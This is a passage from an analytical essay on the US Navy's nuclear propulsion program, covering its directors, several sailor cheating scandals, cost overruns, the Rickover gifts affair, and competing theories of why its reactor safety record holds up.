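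The arrangement survived one large reorganization. In 1999 Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-independent agency within the Energy Department that took over its nuclear weapons work, and made the director of Naval Reactors one of its deputy administrators. *50 USC 2406*, as published by OpenJurist, assigned the deputy administrator all the functions in the 1982 order and kept the order in full force except where the new section specified otherwise. The director now reported to the energy secretary through the new agency's administrator instead of an assistant secretary.

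Congress made the latest change on December 18, 2025, when it repealed the 1984 provision and restated it in the part of the federal code that covers the armed forces. The new section, which Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* reproduces, is a single sentence that keeps the order in force "until changed by law". The move reorganized the code without weakening the director's position. But Congress passes a long defense bill almost every year, and a determined chairman could put a substantive change into one without much public notice.

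### Eight directors

| Director | In office | Length of service |
|---|---|---|
| Hyman Rickover | February 1949 to January 1982 | 33 years |
| Kinnaird McKee | February 1982 to October 1988 | 6 years, 8 months |
| Bruce DeMars | October 1988 to September 1996 | 7 years, 11 months |
| Frank Bowman | September 1996 to November 2004 | 8 years, 1 month |
| Kirkland Donald | November 2004 to November 2012 | 8 years |
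| John Richardson | November 2012 to August 2015 | 2 years, 9 months |
| James Caldwell | August 2015 to January 2024 | 8 years, 5 months |
| William Houston | Since January 2024 | In office |

The six directors who have held and left the post since Rickover served an average of seven years. Richardson left early to become Chief of Naval Operations, so the eight-year term does not stop the Navy from promoting a director it wants elsewhere. The chance of promotion might give an ambitious director a reason to avoid offending the people who decide on it, a pressure that a long final posting is supposed to remove.

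Although the order allows a civilian director, every one of Rickover's successors has been an admiral who had commanded a nuclear submarine. Rickover was an engineering specialist whose only command was a minesweeper, for three months in 1937. His successors know much better than he did what a captain needs in combat, but they have also spent their careers among the people they must judge.

McKee's path was typical of those who followed. The Naval Historical Foundation's *ADM McKee Oral History Subjects Covered* (2014) lists his interview with Rickover, Nuclear Power School, training on the Nautilus prototype in Idaho and service on the submarine Skipjack, where Rickover joined the first sea trials. McKee knew the program's methods from more than twenty years of working under them.

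The engineers at headquarters also provided continuity. Those who made it through their first tour could stay for decades, and the senior ones trained and questioned the newcomers, so a change of director did not remove the people who knew the reasons for old specifications. Selection and training also changed little. Krahn's account, apparently from the 1990s, describes much the same interviews and examinations as Rickover did in 1979.

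Houston received his commission in 1990, so he is the first director Rickover could not have interviewed. He was still in office on August 5, 2026, when he met a reactor servicing team at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard (Bourque, *Adm. William Houston Visits Portsmouth Naval Shipyard*, 2026). His full term would run until January 2032.

Several of the officials around Houston have changed. The Senate had confirmed Admiral Daryl Caudle as Chief of Naval Operations by August 1, 2025 (Ceder, 2025, *Senate confirms new top Navy leader, vice chief for Space Force*). A year later, Rear Admiral Pete Small became acting head of the Naval Sea Systems Command (Jamison, 2026, *Pete Small Named Acting NAVSEA Commander After Downey Retirement*). On September 1, 2026, President Trump said he was nominating Hung Cao as Navy secretary (Ceder, 2026, *Trump to nominate Hung Cao as Navy secretary*). If the Senate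 confirms him, Cao will be one of the two officials who can jointly end Houston's term.

### Hampton, Memphis and Charleston

Williams writes that the personal accountability Rickover instilled is still fundamental to the organization. Three cases between 2007 and 2014 give reason to question that. In each, nuclear-trained sailors falsified or cheated on something the program used to judge whether a reactor was being run properly.

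The first was on the attack submarine Hampton. Technicians regularly sample the reactor's cooling water because impurities can slowly corrode the metal. In September 2007, a routine examination found that sailors on Hampton had skipped the daily checks for more than a month and had filled in the records as if they had done them. The Navy punished six members of the crew and in October removed the captain, Commander Michael Portland. It said that the reactor had not been damaged and that nobody had been in danger. Because corrosion is slow, the missed checks may well have done no harm, but the crew could not have known that when they falsified the records.

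An investigation in late 2010 found that sailors on the submarine Memphis, based in Connecticut, had cheated on the examinations that nuclear-trained sailors take to stay qualified. According to the investigators' report, which the Associated Press obtained, sailors received answers by email beforehand, took the examination without a proctor and openly asked officers for the answer key. The Navy disciplined roughly 13 people, about a tenth of the crew, and removed the captain. It is not clear how long the cheating had gone on, but the open requests to officers suggest that it had become normal. The Navy called it a rare lapse, though some former submarine officers told the Associated Press that such cheating was more common.

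The third and largest case involved instructors at the Charleston training site. Enlisted instructors there must pass a written examination before they can supervise the engineering watch on a moored training ship, which has a live reactor. In February 2014, someone offered the answers to a senior sailor, who reported the offer. The Navy announced the case the next day and estimated that 20 to 30 people were involved. By August, its investigators had implicated 78. Richardson, then the director, told the Associated Press that the Navy was expelling at least 34 sailors, that 10 more were under criminal investigation and that the cheating went back at least seven years.

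### Did the program catch itself?

A defender of the program can point out that its own people found the trouble. Examiners caught the Hampton crew after about a month. At Charleston one sailor refused to take part, and the Navy told the public before it knew how serious the problem was. The punishments were severe and reached the captains of both submarines. The written exams were also only one of several requirements. The instructors had stood supervised watches and passed through oral questioning, and Richardson maintained that they had operated the reactors safely.

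That defense is more convincing for Hampton than for Charleston. Training sites are among the most closely observed places in the program, and in Rickover's time four separate groups wrote to him about each prototype every week. Yet none of the equivalent checks stopped the cheating at Charleston for seven years. The cheaters were the people who signed off that students knew their systems. Their cheating had begun by 2007, the year of the Hampton case, so it continued through the punishments on both submarines and any warnings headquarters sent out afterward.

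Each of the 34 expelled sailors was probably very unlikely to report the scheme. If each had independently had a 10 percent chance of reporting it when he first learned of it, the chance that all 34 would have kept quiet is 0.9³⁴, or about 3 percent. That chance reaches 50 percent only if each sailor had about a 2 percent chance of reporting it. The average chance across the whole site was probably higher, because a cheater chooses carefully whom to approach. Still, the program's methods depend on people reporting bad news about their own work, and these 34 did not.

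The stolen answer key could have stayed useful for the scheme's seven years only if the examination questions changed very little. Rickover's auditors had criticized a shipyard for reusing old questions in its test for crane operators, but it seems nobody checked the program's own instructors closely enough for the same practice.

Richardson's assurance about safety is awkward for the program whether or not it was correct. If sailors who had cheated could still run the reactor well, some of the examination was unnecessary for the job, and they may have cheated partly because they knew it. Otherwise, unqualified people were supervising a live reactor. In either case, the program would have to make changes beyond expelling the cheaters.

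The Charleston case is best read as a serious failure that the normal checks missed and that the program handled well once somebody reported it. It does not prove that the culture had decayed since Rickover left. There may have been as much cheating in his day, when sailors passed answers by hand and left no emails for investigators to find.

### A living culture or inherited forms

A crew that fakes its paperwork can produce the same logs as a crew that understands its work, so to tell them apart an inspector has to look for something that is hard to fake.

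A statistical check of the chemistry logs might have exposed the Hampton crew sooner, because people who invent numbers tend to repeat favorite digits or make the numbers vary less from day to day than real measurements do. The program could also compare each sailor's written exam marks with how well he answers an outsider's unannounced questions. If a whole unit does much better on the written exam, either the exam is poor or someone got the answers beforehand.

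How a program treats honest failure matters at least as much. Suppose a technician oversleeps and misses a sample. If reporting it brings a reprimand and more training, the record will contain some embarrassing gaps that headquarters can learn from. If reporting it would end his career, he will hide it, and headquarters will learn very little from the perfect record. Rickover's program made this problem harder by demanding strict compliance and punishing failure severely. An inspector should worry more about a log with no missed samples over several years than about one with a few.

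People also need a way to challenge a rule they think is pointless. Elaine Thomas, the metallurgist at the Bradken foundry, thought one of the Navy's steel tests was stupid, so she changed the results. If she had written to the Navy instead, its engineers could have explained the reason for the test or dropped it. A fair measure of whether sailors and technicians still think about the rules, or merely sign for them, would be how many such challenges they make and what share lead to a change. The program does not appear to publish either figure.

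The hardest test is whether a subordinate will stop the director. When Rickover, aged 81, gave orders during a dangerous maneuver on La Jolla in 1981, the crew included some of the best-trained submariners in the world, who were fully qualified to see that it was going wrong. An executive order can't ensure that an officer would now interrupt a four-star admiral in that position. That depends on what has happened to officers who did so over smaller things.

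## What the method cost

The officers aboard La Jolla had learned to fear Rickover long before they went to sea with him, usually at their first interview. Critics most often accuse him of humiliating, frightening and overworking the people under him. They also blame him for slow submarines and expensive cruisers, and fault his contempt for his superiors. Some of these problems came from measures that improved safety, while others came from his temper or his desire for control.

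### Interviews and long hours

The foreword to Duncan's history calls Rickover's interviews with candidates "legendary for their invective, unfairness, and personal destructiveness". People quietly coached candidates on what to expect, and Rickover seldom asked about nuclear engineering. The foreword judges the men he rejected to be as good as the men he accepted, and concludes that the interviews existed to establish his dominance from the start.

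Elmo Zumwalt, who became Chief of Naval Operations in 1970, described his interview with Rickover in his memoir *On Watch*. Rickover insulted him and repeatedly sent him out of the room to think of better answers. Rickover then accepted him, but Zumwalt took command of a conventional ship instead.

Rickover's defenders say he was testing how a young officer behaved under pressure. Some candidates valued the experience. Rickover asked Jimmy Carter whether he had always done his best at the Naval Academy. When Carter admitted he had not, Rickover asked why, and Carter later used the question as the title of a book. But Rickover could have asked it without insulting anyone. And if the rejected candidates were as good as those he accepted, his interview added little to what his staff had already done.

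The long hours are harder to judge. According to the foreword, nobody worked longer than Rickover, and his usual punishment for a deficiency was unpaid overtime until the person had fixed it. Checking every weld record takes time, so safety required some of this work. But tired engineers make more mistakes, and a small headquarters could have hired more people.

### Why officers left

Too many nuclear submarine officers were leaving, so in 1969 Congress authorized a bonus of up to $15,000 for those who agreed to serve four more years. That was at most $3,750 a year, or roughly $33,000 in today's money. In recent years the Navy has offered many submarine officers $30,000 or more for each extra year. The bonus is still worth about as much as it was under Rickover, which suggests that most officers who leave do so because of the months at sea, the workload and the good civilian jobs available.

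A low retention rate can also look worse than it is, because the Navy needs only about one junior officer in three to stay for the next job. An attack submarine has about nine junior officers in nuclear jobs and three nuclear-trained department heads, and both kinds of tour last about three years. If fewer than a third stay, those who do spend more time at sea, which may drive some of them out too. The Navy does not appear to publish a consistent series of retention rates from the 1960s to today, so outsiders cannot tell how many officers Rickover himself drove away.

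### The record without the abuse

By most accounts, Rickover's successors have treated people more politely while keeping his examinations, reports and technical standards. The program had accumulated roughly 2,200 reactor-years of operation when he left in 1982 (extrapolating from his 1979 count) and about 7,700 by the end of 2025, all without a reported reactor accident. About 70 percent of that experience came after he left.

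This is good evidence that the program does not need an abusive director to keep its safety record, but weaker evidence that it didn't need one in the early years. Later directors had a law protecting their position and contractors who already knew that Naval Reactors would reject bad work. Rickover had neither in 1950. But he got a shipyard's attention by making it tear out suspect pipe, and a polite director with the same authority could have given the same order.

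### Does fear hide bad news?

People who fear their boss may hide problems from him. In *The Rickover Effect* (1992), however, Theodore Rockwell, Rickover's technical director, describes an office where engineers were expected to argue with Rickover, often loudly, and where he listened to people who had the facts. Rickover said in a 1981 speech at Columbia University that a subordinate who always agreed with his superior was useless.

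Rockwell admired Rickover and stayed for years, while people who could not stand the shouting were less likely to stay and write a memoir. Rickover could also welcome an argument about the facts and still get rid of people who challenged his authority. An engineer could tell him that a valve was badly designed, but telling him that he was too old to direct a sea trial was much riskier.

A simple calculation shows when fear is likely to bring problems out. Suppose a manager finds a defect:

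- *R* is what it costs him to report it, such as a humiliating telephone call and a lost weekend.
- *H* is what it costs him if he hides it and Rickover finds out, perhaps his job.
- *p* is the chance that Rickover finds out.

If he thinks only of himself, he reports the defect when *R* < *pH*. If being caught is ten times as bad as reporting, he reports whenever the chance of discovery is above one in ten. The chance is well above that for a cracked weld, because a field representative, the laboratory and the yard's own inspectors may all see it, but it may be lower for a water sample that one sailor skipped on a night watch.

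Rickover encouraged honesty by requiring overlapping reports, which made hidden problems more likely to be discovered, and by punishing concealment severely. But he also humiliated people who brought him bad news, which gave them a reason to hide whatever they thought nobody else would notice. The inspections and the penalties for lying improved safety, but the insults worked against it.

### The choice of the Los Angeles class

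Norman Polmar and Thomas Allen argue in their biography *Rickover: Controversy and Genius* (1982) that Rickover's control over reactors gave him a veto over submarine design, and that he used it to block better ideas. Their best-known example is the Los Angeles class of attack submarines.

In the 1960s most American nuclear submarines used the same standard reactor plant, of about 15,000 horsepower. Rickover wanted a fast submarine to escort aircraft carriers, and proposed adapting a surface ship's reactor to deliver about 30,000. A Navy design group preferred a smaller submarine, known as CONFORM, with a plant of about 20,000 horsepower. Supporters of CONFORM thought it could be nearly as fast as Rickover's submarine and dive deeper.

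John Foster, the Defense Department's research chief, at first opposed Rickover's plan for a fast submarine. In January 1968 a Soviet submarine kept up with the carrier Enterprise at about 30 knots, faster than American intelligence had thought possible. Rickover's allies in Congress pressed for the submarine, and Foster gave way that year.

Doubling the power did not come close to doubling the speed. The Los Angeles class displaced about 6,900 tons submerged, roughly 1.45 times as much as the previous class, the Sturgeon. For hulls of similar shape, the area rubbing against the water grows as displacement to the power of two-thirds, and the power needed grows with that area and the cube of the speed:

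- Area: 1.45^(2/3) ≈ 1.28 times as much.
- Speed: (2 ÷ 1.28)^(1/3) ≈ 1.16 times as fast.

That would raise a speed of 26 knots, a common estimate for the Sturgeon class, to about 30. To save weight, the designers gave the new submarine a lighter hull. Published accounts put its test depth at about 950 feet, compared with 1,300 for the Sturgeon class. Early ships of the class were also poorly suited to surfacing through Arctic ice.

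Polmar and Allen have a good case that Rickover's choice gave the Navy submarines that were somewhat more expensive and couldn't dive quite as deep. It is less clear that the choice was wrong. The Navy built 62 of the submarines, more than any other nuclear class. CONFORM was never built, and Rickover thought every reactor looked good on paper. But whether a submarine should be faster or dive deeper is mostly a tactical question, and his expertise in reactor safety gave him no special authority to settle it.

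The broader claim that Rickover halted innovation in submarine design is weaker. He developed sodium-cooled and natural-circulation reactor plants, and he built two submarines, Tullibee and Glenard P. Lipscomb, that used electric motors to avoid noisy gears. Both were slow, and the Navy did not build more like them at the time, but its new Columbia-class missile submarines will use electric drive.

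The first attack submarines designed after Rickover left, the Seawolf class of the 1990s, were faster and quieter than the Los Angeles class. Without his veto, the Navy also regained diving depth, as the Seawolfs could reportedly dive much deeper, but it did not get a lower price. The submarines were so expensive that the Navy bought only three of the 29 it had planned.

Reactor design has since slowed for other reasons. The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification* describes a 22-year gap, the longest in the program's history, between the Columbia plant and the plant for the next attack submarine. Spending on new buildings had left less money for longer-term research for a decade, and important design skills were atrophying. The department wants $96.6 million for the next submarine's plant in fiscal 2027, rising to $317.6 million in 2031. It also plans to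 put some of the new technology into later Virginia-class submarines, partly to keep the design teams in practice.

### The dispute over highly enriched fuel

Arms-control specialists who want the Navy to switch to low-enriched fuel worry about theft and about the example the United States sets. Under the usual inspection agreements, a country can withdraw nuclear material from international inspection while using it for naval propulsion. A government that wanted a bomb could claim to need weapons-grade uranium for submarines and cite the American Navy as a precedent.

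The program objects to low-enriched fuel mainly because of its performance. Fuel enriched to 19.75 percent needs about 4.7 times as much uranium as fuel enriched to 93 percent to hold the same amount of uranium-235 (93 ÷ 19.75). To compensate, engineers could pack the uranium more densely, enlarge the core or refuel the ship more often. France uses low-enriched fuel in its nuclear warships and refuels them about every ten years. Its experience shows that the fuel can work in a submarine, but the American Navy would have to give up cores that last for the life of the ship unless it developed a much better fuel.

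In 2016 Congress approved $5 million for Naval Reactors to study a change to low-enriched fuel, and the next year two Democratic lawmakers urged the Energy Department to move faster, Gardner (2017) reported for Reuters. The Navy and energy secretaries later wrote to congressional leaders that the fuel would make a reactor "inherently less capable, more expensive", and unlikely to last as long as a submarine. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which favors the research, quotes the letter and notes that Congress kept funding the work anyway. Admiral Caldwell, then the program's director, told senators that "success would not be guaranteed", according to Defense Daily.

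The program shows no sign of giving up highly enriched fuel. In April 2026 Houston told senators that it was planning uranium enrichment to meet the Navy's needs "into the next century". The Energy Department's 2027 request for Naval Reactors has no separate line for low-enriched fuel, though much of the earlier money for research on that fuel went through the department's nonproliferation office. If the next attack submarine gets a highly enriched core that lasts as long as the ship, the choice will be hard to reverse for decades.

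Refusing to switch to low-enriched fuel preserves the reactors' endurance but does not protect against accidents. That fuel even has a small safety advantage, because its extra uranium-238 helps to steady the reactor. The program may be right that the military loss from switching would be too great, but Congress has to rely heavily on the program's own engineers for that judgment.

### An all-nuclear surface fleet

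Rickover also wanted nuclear power for the cruisers that escorted aircraft carriers. A nuclear escort can steam at high speed for weeks without meeting a tanker. In 1964 the carrier Enterprise and two nuclear escorts, Long Beach and Bainbridge, sailed around the world in 65 days without refueling.

Zumwalt accepted nuclear power for submarines and carriers but opposed it for most other warships. The Navy was retiring many ships built during the Second World War, and he thought it needed large numbers of cheaper ones to protect the sea lanes. He called his plan a "high-low mix" of a few very capable ships and many simple ones. A nuclear escort could be better than any conventional ship and still be a bad purchase, because it could be in only one place at a time. A carrier with nuclear escorts also still needed supply ships, because its aircraft used fuel and bombs.

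Rickover took the argument to Congress. In 1974 it passed a law declaring that the major warships of the Navy's striking forces should be nuclear-powered unless the president found that this was not in the national interest. Congress repealed the law in 1978.

The Navy built nine nuclear cruisers and retired all of them between 1993 and 1999. The four newest, the Virginia class, served for only 16 to 19 years, about half as long as such ships can last. They needed expensive new reactor cores just as the defense budget was shrinking after the Cold War, and conventional cruisers had better radar and missile systems. In a 1996 study, the Navy put the cost of operating a Virginia-class cruiser at $40 million a year, compared with $28 million for a conventional Ticonderoga-class cruiser.

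Part of this was bad luck, since nobody in 1974 could have known that the Soviet Union would collapse. But later analysis also supported Zumwalt. In 2011 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that nuclear power would add about 19 percent to the lifetime cost of the new destroyers and amphibious ships it studied, unless oil prices rose quickly. The Navy has not commissioned a nuclear surface warship other than a carrier since 1980. None of this extra cost was necessary for reactor safety, because a conventionally powered cruiser has no reactor to make safe.

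### The spent-fuel building in Idaho

The program's largest recent overrun is on a building. Used naval fuel goes to Idaho, where workers examine it and pack it for storage in a plant that dates from the 1950s. The old plant cannot unload the long containers that now carry fuel from aircraft carriers, so Naval Reactors started building a replacement in 2018. The estimates have changed four times:

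| Approved | Estimated cost | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | $1.69 billion | Mid-2025 |
| October 2019 | $2.06 billion | Mid-2026 |
| July 2021 | $2.33 billion | Mid-2026 |
| October 2022 | $3.00 billion | September 2028 |
| May 2025 | $4.53 billion | September 2031 |

GAO's *Naval Reactors*, published in December 2024, describes a cracked concrete foundation and a work stoppage of about four months in 2022. The concrete subcontractor had not met the program's quality standards. Fluor, the main contractor, had reported in April 2020 that the construction subcontractor was slow to correct problems. Fluor reported much the same in September 2023, and some corrections were more than a year late.

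Naval Reactors relied on Fluor to explain the overruns, and the project's own managers signed every explanation. The explanations listed a tight labor market, the pandemic, unexpected ground conditions and problems with the concrete subcontractor. GAO found that nobody independent of the project had investigated the causes or produced a full cost estimate for the 2022 revision. The Energy Department requires such an investigation when its projects exceed their approved budgets, but Naval Reactors follows its own version of the department's rules, which left out that requirement. The agency that houses Naval Reactors accepted all six of GAO's recommendations.

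Large nuclear construction projects often run over budget. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) lists 16 other major projects under construction in the same agency, whose combined estimated cost had risen 34 percent, from about $14.2 billion to $19.1 billion. The Idaho building's estimated cost had risen 169 percent, more than that of any of the 16. This is only one project, but it does not support the idea that the program's methods make it good at construction in general.

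Because of the delay, unprocessed carrier fuel is piling up in temporary storage, and program officials expect to need until the early 2040s to process the backlog. They are also planning a second building in Idaho, where used fuel will be examined in detail. The Energy Department currently estimates that it will cost $3.2 billion, within an approved range of $1.6 billion to $5 billion.

In 2019 Naval Reactors arranged for the Energy Department's cleanup office to demolish many of the program's old facilities. GAO reports that Naval Reactors expects the office to finish the work decades sooner and for about $4.8 billion less than the program's own estimate. The office removed the Nautilus prototype for about $117 million, while the program had estimated roughly $870 million, according to Weapons Complex Monitor. That estimate may have included decades of upkeep, so the gap does not prove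 that Naval Reactors would have wasted the difference. But an outside organization found a cheaper way to do work that the program had long treated as its own.

Rickover's engineers could catch a contractor's bad weld because they knew how to weld properly. They lacked that expertise in pouring concrete, and an independent review would have cost a small fraction of the overrun.

### Congress and the General Dynamics gifts

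The 1974 law on nuclear warships was Rickover's boldest use of Congress against his Navy superiors. Zumwalt, the Navy's senior officer, outranked him, but Rickover could tell a committee that the Navy's plan was wrong and expect its members to agree. He had learned early to go over the heads of his immediate superiors. According to the foreword to Duncan's history, he did so in 1947 to get Admiral Chester Nimitz, then Chief of Naval Operations, to support a nuclear submarine.

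Without that habit, the Nautilus might never have been built, or at least not by 1955. But the support that let Rickover stop unsafe work also extended to his views on cruisers and submarine speed, and committees that trusted him on reactors could not easily tell when he was speaking outside his expertise.

It also made him careless about his own conduct. In 1984 the public learned that he had accepted gifts from General Dynamics, the parent company of Electric Boat. A Navy board of three senior officials valued them at $67,628 between 1961 and 1977, or about $4,000 a year. Time's *Fresh Fish for Rickover* gives a slightly higher total and reports that he had demanded some of the gifts. The gifts included diamond earrings and a jade pendant, worth $1,125 together, and $1,871 for cleaning his suits. The Associated Press's *Knives Made from Buffalo Horns Went to Rickover* (1985) reports that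 the company also bought two water buffalo horns to fill a request that resulted in a set of fruit knives.

On May 21, 1985, Lehman issued Rickover a letter of censure, which he described as "the maximum punitive action" available (Los Angeles Times, *Rickover Censure Follows Long, Stormy Career*, 1985). He also fined General Dynamics $676,283, ten times the value of the gifts. Lehman called the gifts "clearly unethical and possibly illegal" but said that people should see "these little trinkets" in the context of Rickover's whole career (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

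Rickover said that no gift had affected his decisions. His behavior supports this, since he spent the 1970s accusing the company of padding its claims and asking prosecutors to investigate. The accusations against him came from a former head of Electric Boat who had fled to Greece while under indictment for taking kickbacks, and Lehman was an old enemy of his. But the company paid the fine, and Time's *Overrun Silent, Overrun Deep* reports that its executives regarded the favors as part of the cost of doing business and keeping Rickover happy.

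That is closer to a powerful customer taking what he wants than to a bribe, but Rickover had banned his staff from even socializing with contractors. A field representative who accepted earrings from a shipyard would probably have lost his job within days. The Navy did not set up its board until November 1984, seven years after the last gift the board counted and almost three years after Rickover left office.

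## Rival explanations of the safety record

Rickover's admirers usually credit the program's safety record to the culture he built. But there are at least eight possible explanations for it, and several have little to do with how he managed people:

- The crews train hard, and people report bad news and follow procedures.
- Small water-cooled reactors are forgiving, so almost any competent navy could run them safely.
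- Congress pays for generous margins, repeated inspections and early replacement of doubtful parts.
- The program recruits people who would do well anywhere.
- Directors and senior engineers stay long enough to learn the plants and answer for their decisions.
- The plants are small and of a few standard types, so a lesson from one applies to many.
- The Navy is the only customer, and no shareholder loses money when a reactor stops.
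- The program has been lucky.

Nobody can rerun the program with one of these removed. The available evidence comes from research on other dangerous organizations and from other navies.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought better management could not prevent every accident like the one at Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, he called the industry's new training program and design changes useful but minor.

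Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) attributes some accidents to two properties of the technology, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, the parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part spreads quickly to others, which leaves little time to intervene. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, but the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow called such accidents normal because he argued that systems with both properties will sooner or later have them.

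He also thought the two properties required opposite kinds of management. People facing a confusing plant need freedom to work out what is happening, which centralized control takes away. People with only seconds to act need a response fixed in advance, which they lose when control is decentralized.

In their 1995 study of American nuclear submarines, *Culture and High Reliability Organizations*, Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender argued that a strong culture can support a strict hierarchy. Officers who have had the same training and examinations learn to think as headquarters does, so headquarters can trust them to make decisions at sea. The study applied Perrow's theory to a single successful case, apparently drawing on Bierly's experience as a submarine officer. It explains how culture could prevent accidents, but it has no failed program for comparison, so it cannot show that culture was the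 reason for the submarines' safety record.

Perrow's own theory may explain the record just as well. Rickover's design rules called for simple systems, large margins and a plant that settled by itself after a disturbance, all of which reduce complexity or loosen coupling. If the effect was large enough, naval reactors were never the kind of system in which Perrow thought accidents were inevitable.

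If the reactor and the submarine are considered as one system, however, the loss of Thresher is close to what Perrow meant by a normal accident. Thresher lost propulsion at about the time that ice was probably blocking the compressed air it needed to empty its ballast tanks. The program does not count the loss as a reactor accident.

### The flight-deck studies

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that seemed to contradict Perrow's prediction. Researchers now call these high-reliability organizations, meaning that they run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. The first three they studied were the federal air traffic control system, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and the Navy's aircraft carriers.

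The carrier researchers followed Carl Vinson and Enterprise under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. Both ships had nuclear reactors, but the researchers studied the flight deck. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how the crew sets the four engines that absorb the force of each landing. As many as a dozen people listen for mistakes as others call out the settings. Aircraft had landed on Enterprise 250,000 times, which took about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in twenty years.

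The flight deck differed from Rickover's program in how it distributed authority and how long people stayed in their jobs. Its lowest-ranking sailor could stop operations without permission, and planners settled the next day's flights by arguing more or less as equals. The crew turned over almost completely about every forty months, but long-serving chief petty officers moved between similar ships and taught the newcomers, which kept the experience in the fleet. Rickover may have been right that reactor engineering needs long tenure, but long tenure isn't necessary for all dangerous work.

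Later researchers condensed such findings into five traits, which *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarizes. Naval Reactors clearly has the first, a preoccupation with failure that leads people to study every near miss. It fits others less well. The list also includes practice at improvising and sharing anomaly reports freely with anyone who might understand them, but Rickover wanted strict compliance and had the reports sent to him. If both the carriers and Naval Reactors are highly reliable, some of the five traits are probably unnecessary.

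### Studying only the survivors

In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts acknowledges the research's main weakness. The project began with organizations that could have failed and had not, and she writes that most work in the field "still selects on the dependent variable", choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. If every successful organization trains constantly, training may be the reason they succeed, but not if the failed ones trained constantly too. Researchers who study only successes can't tell which is the case.

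Roberts adds that the team knew little about how the organizations had developed, so it may have mistaken leftover practices for causes of safety. She retells a story, probably invented, about an army gun crew on the eve of the Second World War. One man always stood aside with his fist clenched when the gun fired, and nobody knew why until a veteran explained that the man's job had once been to hold the horses. Some of Rickover's practices may be just as useless, and even the most detailed description of the program would not reveal which ones.

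Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that the Berkeley cases never tested Perrow's theory. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. These systems are loosely coupled, so Perrow would expect them to be safe. Dulac and colleagues also note that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other risky activities. Enterprise, one of the carriers in the Berkeley study, hit a rock off San Diego, and Rochlin and colleagues suspected that an unusually demanding exercise had contributed.

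They also criticize Perrow, who in their view considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups. Backups do make a system more complex. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke loose, blocked the coolant and partly melted the core. But engineers can also remove a hazard or simplify the design, as Rickover tried to do.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used national security archives to test both theories on the American nuclear weapons force, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wrongly wired and sent pilots to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An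 officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Sagan thought such cases showed that the clean record owed much to luck, and that the military had not learned enough from its close calls. A defender of high-reliability theory could reply that the officer did stop the fighters. Without an agreed way to judge how close a near miss came to disaster, both sides can claim the same evidence. Sagan had the records of the near misses, but an outsider could not write a similar book about Naval Reactors because the captains' incident reports are not public.

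### Soviet water-cooled reactors

The Soviet Navy provides the cases of failure that the Berkeley research lacked. Except in K-27 and its other submarines with liquid-metal-cooled reactors, it used pressurized water reactors like the American ones.

On July 4, 1961, K-19 was in the North Atlantic when a pipe failed in the cooling system of one of its two reactors. The reactor shut down, but the plant had no built-in backup to remove the remaining heat. Crew members went into the reactor compartment and welded together a new water line. The new line cooled the reactor, but eight men died of radiation injuries within weeks.

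The K-431 accident happened at a naval yard near Vladivostok on August 10, 1985. Workers had just refueled one of the submarine's reactors when the lid failed a leak test, so they lifted it again with the control rods attached. By the usual account, the wake of a passing boat rocked the floating crane, which pulled the lid too high. With the rods partly out, a chain reaction began and caused a steam explosion that killed ten men. Workers refueling the submarine K-11 had made much the same mistake in February 1965.

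At least two other water-cooled plants, on K-140 in 1968 and K-320 in 1970, also had uncontrolled chain reactions. If the two navies had equal reactor experience and equal risk, the chance that all five accidents would be Soviet would be (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent. If only K-19, K-11 and K-431 are counted, the chance would be about 12 percent.

A broader count of accidents makes luck look less likely. Oxford University Press' *Innovation and safety in high-risk organizations* (2014) lists at least 15 Soviet accidents after 1963 that destroyed a submarine or badly damaged its reactor. The American Navy had one such loss, Scorpion. If each of these 16 accidents had been equally likely to happen to either navy, the chance that the Americans would have at most one would be 17 in 65,536, or about 1 in 4,000. Because the count includes fires and sinkings, it is better evidence about submarine safety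 in general than about reactor safety.

The two navies differed in more than their organization. The Soviet Union rushed K-19 into service because it was trying to catch up. Its submarines had to attack carrier groups as well as other submarines, while American attack submarines mainly hunted submarines. Soviet crews included many conscripts, and the ports and repair yards were often poor. In *Innovation and Learning in High-Reliability Organizations*, Bierly, Gallagher and Spender (2008) stress design strategy from 1970 to 2000. The Americans improved one basic type of attack submarine in small steps, while the Soviets built several types to try out new ideas. Bierly and colleagues accept that the American approach can hold back more radical designs.

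Variety does not explain the worst water-reactor accidents, however. K-19, K-11 and K-431 all had the same type of reactor, which the Soviet Navy installed in more than fifty submarines. A standard plant helps only if people at one yard learn what went wrong at another. After the refueling accident on K-11, every Soviet yard should have known to secure the control rods before moving the lid, but twenty years later the workers on K-431 either had not learned this or ignored it. Soviet secrecy about accidents probably made such lessons harder to share.

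An Oxford University Press publication gives four reasons for the better American record: more open communication, more widely shared power, officials who dealt with several organizations, and Rickover's advocacy of safety. Shared power is hard to reconcile with Rickover's belief that one person should be responsible for everything. He controlled the reactors, but he needed money from Congress and ships from private yards, and the Navy had its own ideas about submarines. A Soviet leader who wanted a radical design had fewer people to persuade.

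### The British record

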